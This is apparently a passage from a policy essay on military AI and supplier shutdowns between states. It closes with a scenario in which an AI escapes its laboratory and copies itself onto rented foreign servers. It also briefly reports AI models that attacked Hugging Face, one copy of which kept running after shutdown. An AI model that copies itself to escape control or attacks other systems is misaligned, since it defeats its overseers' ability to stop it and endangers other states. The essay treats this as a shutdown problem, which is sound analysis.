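TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to decide what makes an operation "major" and how much a human has to do. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of 200 targets that an AI system chose is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

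The next formal round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網). It is not clear whether that meeting took place or what it covered. The same article reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the September round and planned to use the next one to work out in more detail how to cooperate.

The announcements do not limit a supplier's power to cut off a customer. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese organisations' ability to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. China objected, but the presidents still met. So a government can tolerate a supplier's cut-off in peacetime, at least when it affects commercial computing and the customer has been building its own chips for years. China might respond very differently to the same order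 during a confrontation over Taiwan.

### Restraint without an agreement

A state can also try to reassure its rivals unilaterally. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince a rival that it would not use far more powerful AI to threaten that rival's survival. They favor reassurance for America's own sake, because a frightened rival might start a preventive war.

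They describe two ways to make such a commitment believable. A costly signal is an action or promise that would harm a government with bad intentions, such as a public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken. A foreclosure guarantee makes the harmful act difficult or impossible. Their practical suggestions include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents developers use to define how a model should behave.

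Patell and Guest see two obstacles to costly signals. First, the United States would have to keep its promise of restraint after AI has made it much more powerful, when a damaged reputation may no longer matter to it. An aggressive government could therefore pretend to be restrained until it had that power. Second, governments and their aims change, so a rival may trust the current president and still fear the next one.

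They concede that restraint would be very hard to prove if everyone knew that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power, but easier if the rival were unsure of this. In the earlier example of preventive war, a state preferred war once it put the chance of domination above about 44%. Suppose it sees an 80% chance that AI can give one country lasting dominance, an 80% chance that the United States would then get there, and an 80% chance that it would use its dominance against others. The chance of domination is the product of these, 51%, so the state attacks. If American restraint lowers only the last figure to 60%, the product falls to 38% and the state waits. If the state had been certain of the first two, the same restraint would have left the chance of domination at 60%, and it would still have attacked.

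Patell and Guest write about future systems, but their distinction is also useful for suppliers of today's AI. A public promise never to cut off a foreign hospital is a costly signal, since breaking it would frighten other customers. Giving the hospital a copy of the model to run on its own machines comes close to a foreclosure guarantee. The copy should reassure the hospital more, because the supplier's government can order it to break a promise but can't make it disable a copy that it has no way to disable. The obstacles that Patell and Guest describe are also smaller here, because a supplier that expects to do business with its customers for years will keep caring about its reputation.

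### Comparing the possible limits

Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, proposed in 2014 that the major powers agree not to launch cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Starting with nuclear risks has some diplomatic support. In a joint declaration issued in Shenzhen, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing these risks. However, Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) calls three-way negotiations unrealistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals.

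A ban on attacking named targets requires the parties to name them. If B tells A which data centre runs its missile-warning model, A knows what to avoid, but also what to hit if it decides on war. B might also move its drone-planning model into the same building to protect it. If B names nothing, A may strike the warning model by mistake while trying to slow B's supply convoys. B could instead declare, without giving a location, that it would treat an attack on any AI used for missile warning as an attack on its nuclear forces. That would deter an attacker who knew what the target was, but A could still hit the model by mistake.

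Giving notice before a supplier's shutdown can backfire if the notice is too short, even though it looks like the least controversial measure. OpenAI proposed to give Cursor 76 days, and the Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude. An army that needed 180 days to replace a model and got 76 would face 104 days without one. It would also know exactly when that gap would begin, which would give it a reason to fight before then. If the notice lasts longer than the switch to a fallback takes, most of that reason disappears.

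The requirement to give reasons is a small burden on the supplier and would have helped in June 2026, when British customers lost two models overnight with no explanation. A customer that is told about a security flaw has less cause to suspect hostility than one that is told nothing. But a supplier could lie, and sometimes it can't explain the flaw without helping people exploit it.

A switch that needs two parties' consent can protect a customer or endanger it, depending on what they have to agree to. If A and its customer B must both consent before B's system stops, A can't shut it down alone. But if both must consent for the system to keep running, either can shut it down by refusing.

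| Limit | Effect on first-strike incentives | How to check it | Cost | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks on named targets such as NC3 | Reduces fear while both sides believe in it; leaves the gain from attacking unchanged | The target searches for intrusions, though spying and sabotage can look alike | May show an enemy what to hit | Danzig, for nuclear command systems |
| Notice and reasons before a supplier's shutdown | Reduces pressure if the notice outlasts the switch to a fallback; otherwise sets a deadline for attacking | Easy, because the customer sees when the service stops | Slows the response to misuse | US technology companies want fixed criteria for shutdowns, which is a weaker demand |
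| Consent of two parties to a shutdown | Prevents either party from using the known switch alone | Joint tests, which can't rule out copied keys or a second switch | Either party can block an emergency shutdown | Aarne and Petrie propose joint approval for changes to a chip's rules |
| Local copies and fallbacks | Reduces the gain from attacking first, even without trust | The owner disconnects the system and practises | Money, training and more chances for thieves to steal the model | Kunertova, for NATO |
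| Dispersal of central nodes | Reduces the gain from a physical attack; does little against a shared backdoor | The owner tests whether service survives the loss of a site | Less efficient, and harder to shut down in an emergency | Mazarr |
| Autonomous-incidents agreement | Makes it less likely that a state mistakes an accident for an attack | Each side compares its own records at regular meetings | Reveals something about military AI | Horowitz |
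| Unilateral restraint | Reduces a rival's fear of later domination | Hard for promises; easier when a supplier hands over a working copy | Gives up leverage | Patell and Guest |

Fallbacks and dispersal do most to reduce the reward for striking first. A state can adopt and test these measures alone, without depending on a rival's honesty, and most of them threaten nobody. Dispersal is more debatable than fallbacks, because supporters of MAIM would rather keep AI projects exposed to sabotage, and an army with fifty small sites may lose track of which ones also handle missile warnings.

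Agreements are more useful against mistakes, which fallbacks alone don't prevent. An army with an excellent fallback can keep fighting after its model fails, but it still has to decide whether the failure was an attack and who was behind it. A hotline might help it find out within an hour, or at least delay a wrong conclusion. The two approaches also support each other, because a fallback gives the government time to use the hotline.

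### Shutting down an AI that has escaped

Local copies and dispersed machines make an AI hard for an enemy to stop, but also hard for anyone to stop if it escapes its owner's control. OpenAI overlooked a running copy when it shut down the models that had attacked Hugging Face, and searching other people's computers in several countries would be far harder.

Suppose an AI escapes from a laboratory in state A and copies itself onto rented machines in state B, whose army uses an ordinary copy of the same model to plan its supplies. If A's developer has a remote switch that stops every copy, A can end the emergency within minutes, but it will also disable part of B's army. B can't easily tell whether A has saved it from a dangerous AI or begun a war, because B would see the same thing if A had invented the escape as a pretext.

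A might instead break into the rented machines and delete only the escaped copies. This would spare B's army, but B would see A's government hackers inside its territory and would have only A's assurance that they left nothing behind. Bombing the data centre would be worse. B's radars would show incoming missiles, and A could not provide enough proof of its explanation in the few minutes B had to decide how to respond.

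Alternatively, A could tell B which machines on B's territory the escaped copies are using and how to recognise the copies, and B could disconnect those machines itself. The UN norms of 2015 already ask states to respond to appropriate requests to curb malicious activity that comes from their territory and harms another state's critical infrastructure. This provision is voluntary, like the norm against attacking infrastructure.

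A computer worm called PlugX offers a small-scale precedent. In 2023 Sekoia, a French security company, gained control of an abandoned server that could send orders to infected computers in more than 170 countries. Sekoia could have ordered the worm to delete itself everywhere, but it offered the means to national authorities and let each government decide about the computers in its own country. French authorities began a clean-up with partner countries in 2024. The delay did little harm because nobody was using the server any more, whereas an escaped AI could move to a third country before B finished its legal review of the request.

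B's officials could save time by agreeing to a procedure beforehand. A small team in each country might have standing authority to disconnect suspicious machines for, say, 72 hours while investigators examine them. Disconnecting is a better emergency measure than deleting because B can reverse it if the warning turns out to be false, which reduces both what B loses by cooperating and what A gains by lying.

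A can also make its warning more believable by shutting down its own copies. In an earlier example, each side had 100 units of force, 30 of them controlled by AI, and a first strike that disabled the rival's 30 gave the attacker a 59% chance of winning. If A stops the model everywhere, including in its own army, both sides have 70 units left and the odds are even. An attacker would have no reason to do that, so the shutdown is what Patell and Guest call a costly signal. B would still have to check that A's copies had stopped and that A had no better fallback than B. If A could restore 20 of its 30 units by other means, it would have 90 against B's 70 and win 56% of the time.

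The hardest case is one in which B refuses, perhaps because it doesn't believe the warning or wants to keep a copy of the escaped AI. International lawyers recognise a plea of necessity, which can excuse an otherwise illegal act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The act must also not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. Deleting files from a few rented machines might meet these conditions, but switching off the model that feeds B's army almost certainly would not. Lawyers don't generally accept necessity as an excuse for bombing another country.

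In 1967, Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked Liberian-registered oil tanker, to burn off oil that threatened its coast. The ship lay outside British waters, but no government protested. The danger was visible from the shore, salvage had failed and the crew had left. With an AI on a rented server in B, none of this would be clear. A would have to persuade B, and probably B's allies, with logs and fingerprints of the model, some of which A might prefer to keep secret.

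Much of the conflict between safety and stability comes from who controls the off switch. Stopping a dangerous AI requires someone competent who can turn it off quickly, and for B's army that can be an officer in B. A can use the switch to coerce B only if A controls it. Laws on emergency shutdown could therefore require every important system to have a working switch without giving control of it to the supplier or the supplier's government. A would then depend on B's officer to act on a genuine warning, and an AI clever enough to escape might also be able to deceive him.

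This division doesn't work for cloud services, because the machines are in A and the people who depend on them are in B. A has every right to turn off a dangerous model in its own data centre, and B can't insist on a veto without leaving A's citizens exposed to it. B can ask for a reason within the hour and a hotline for questioning it, but its hospitals and army need a fallback to get through that hour.
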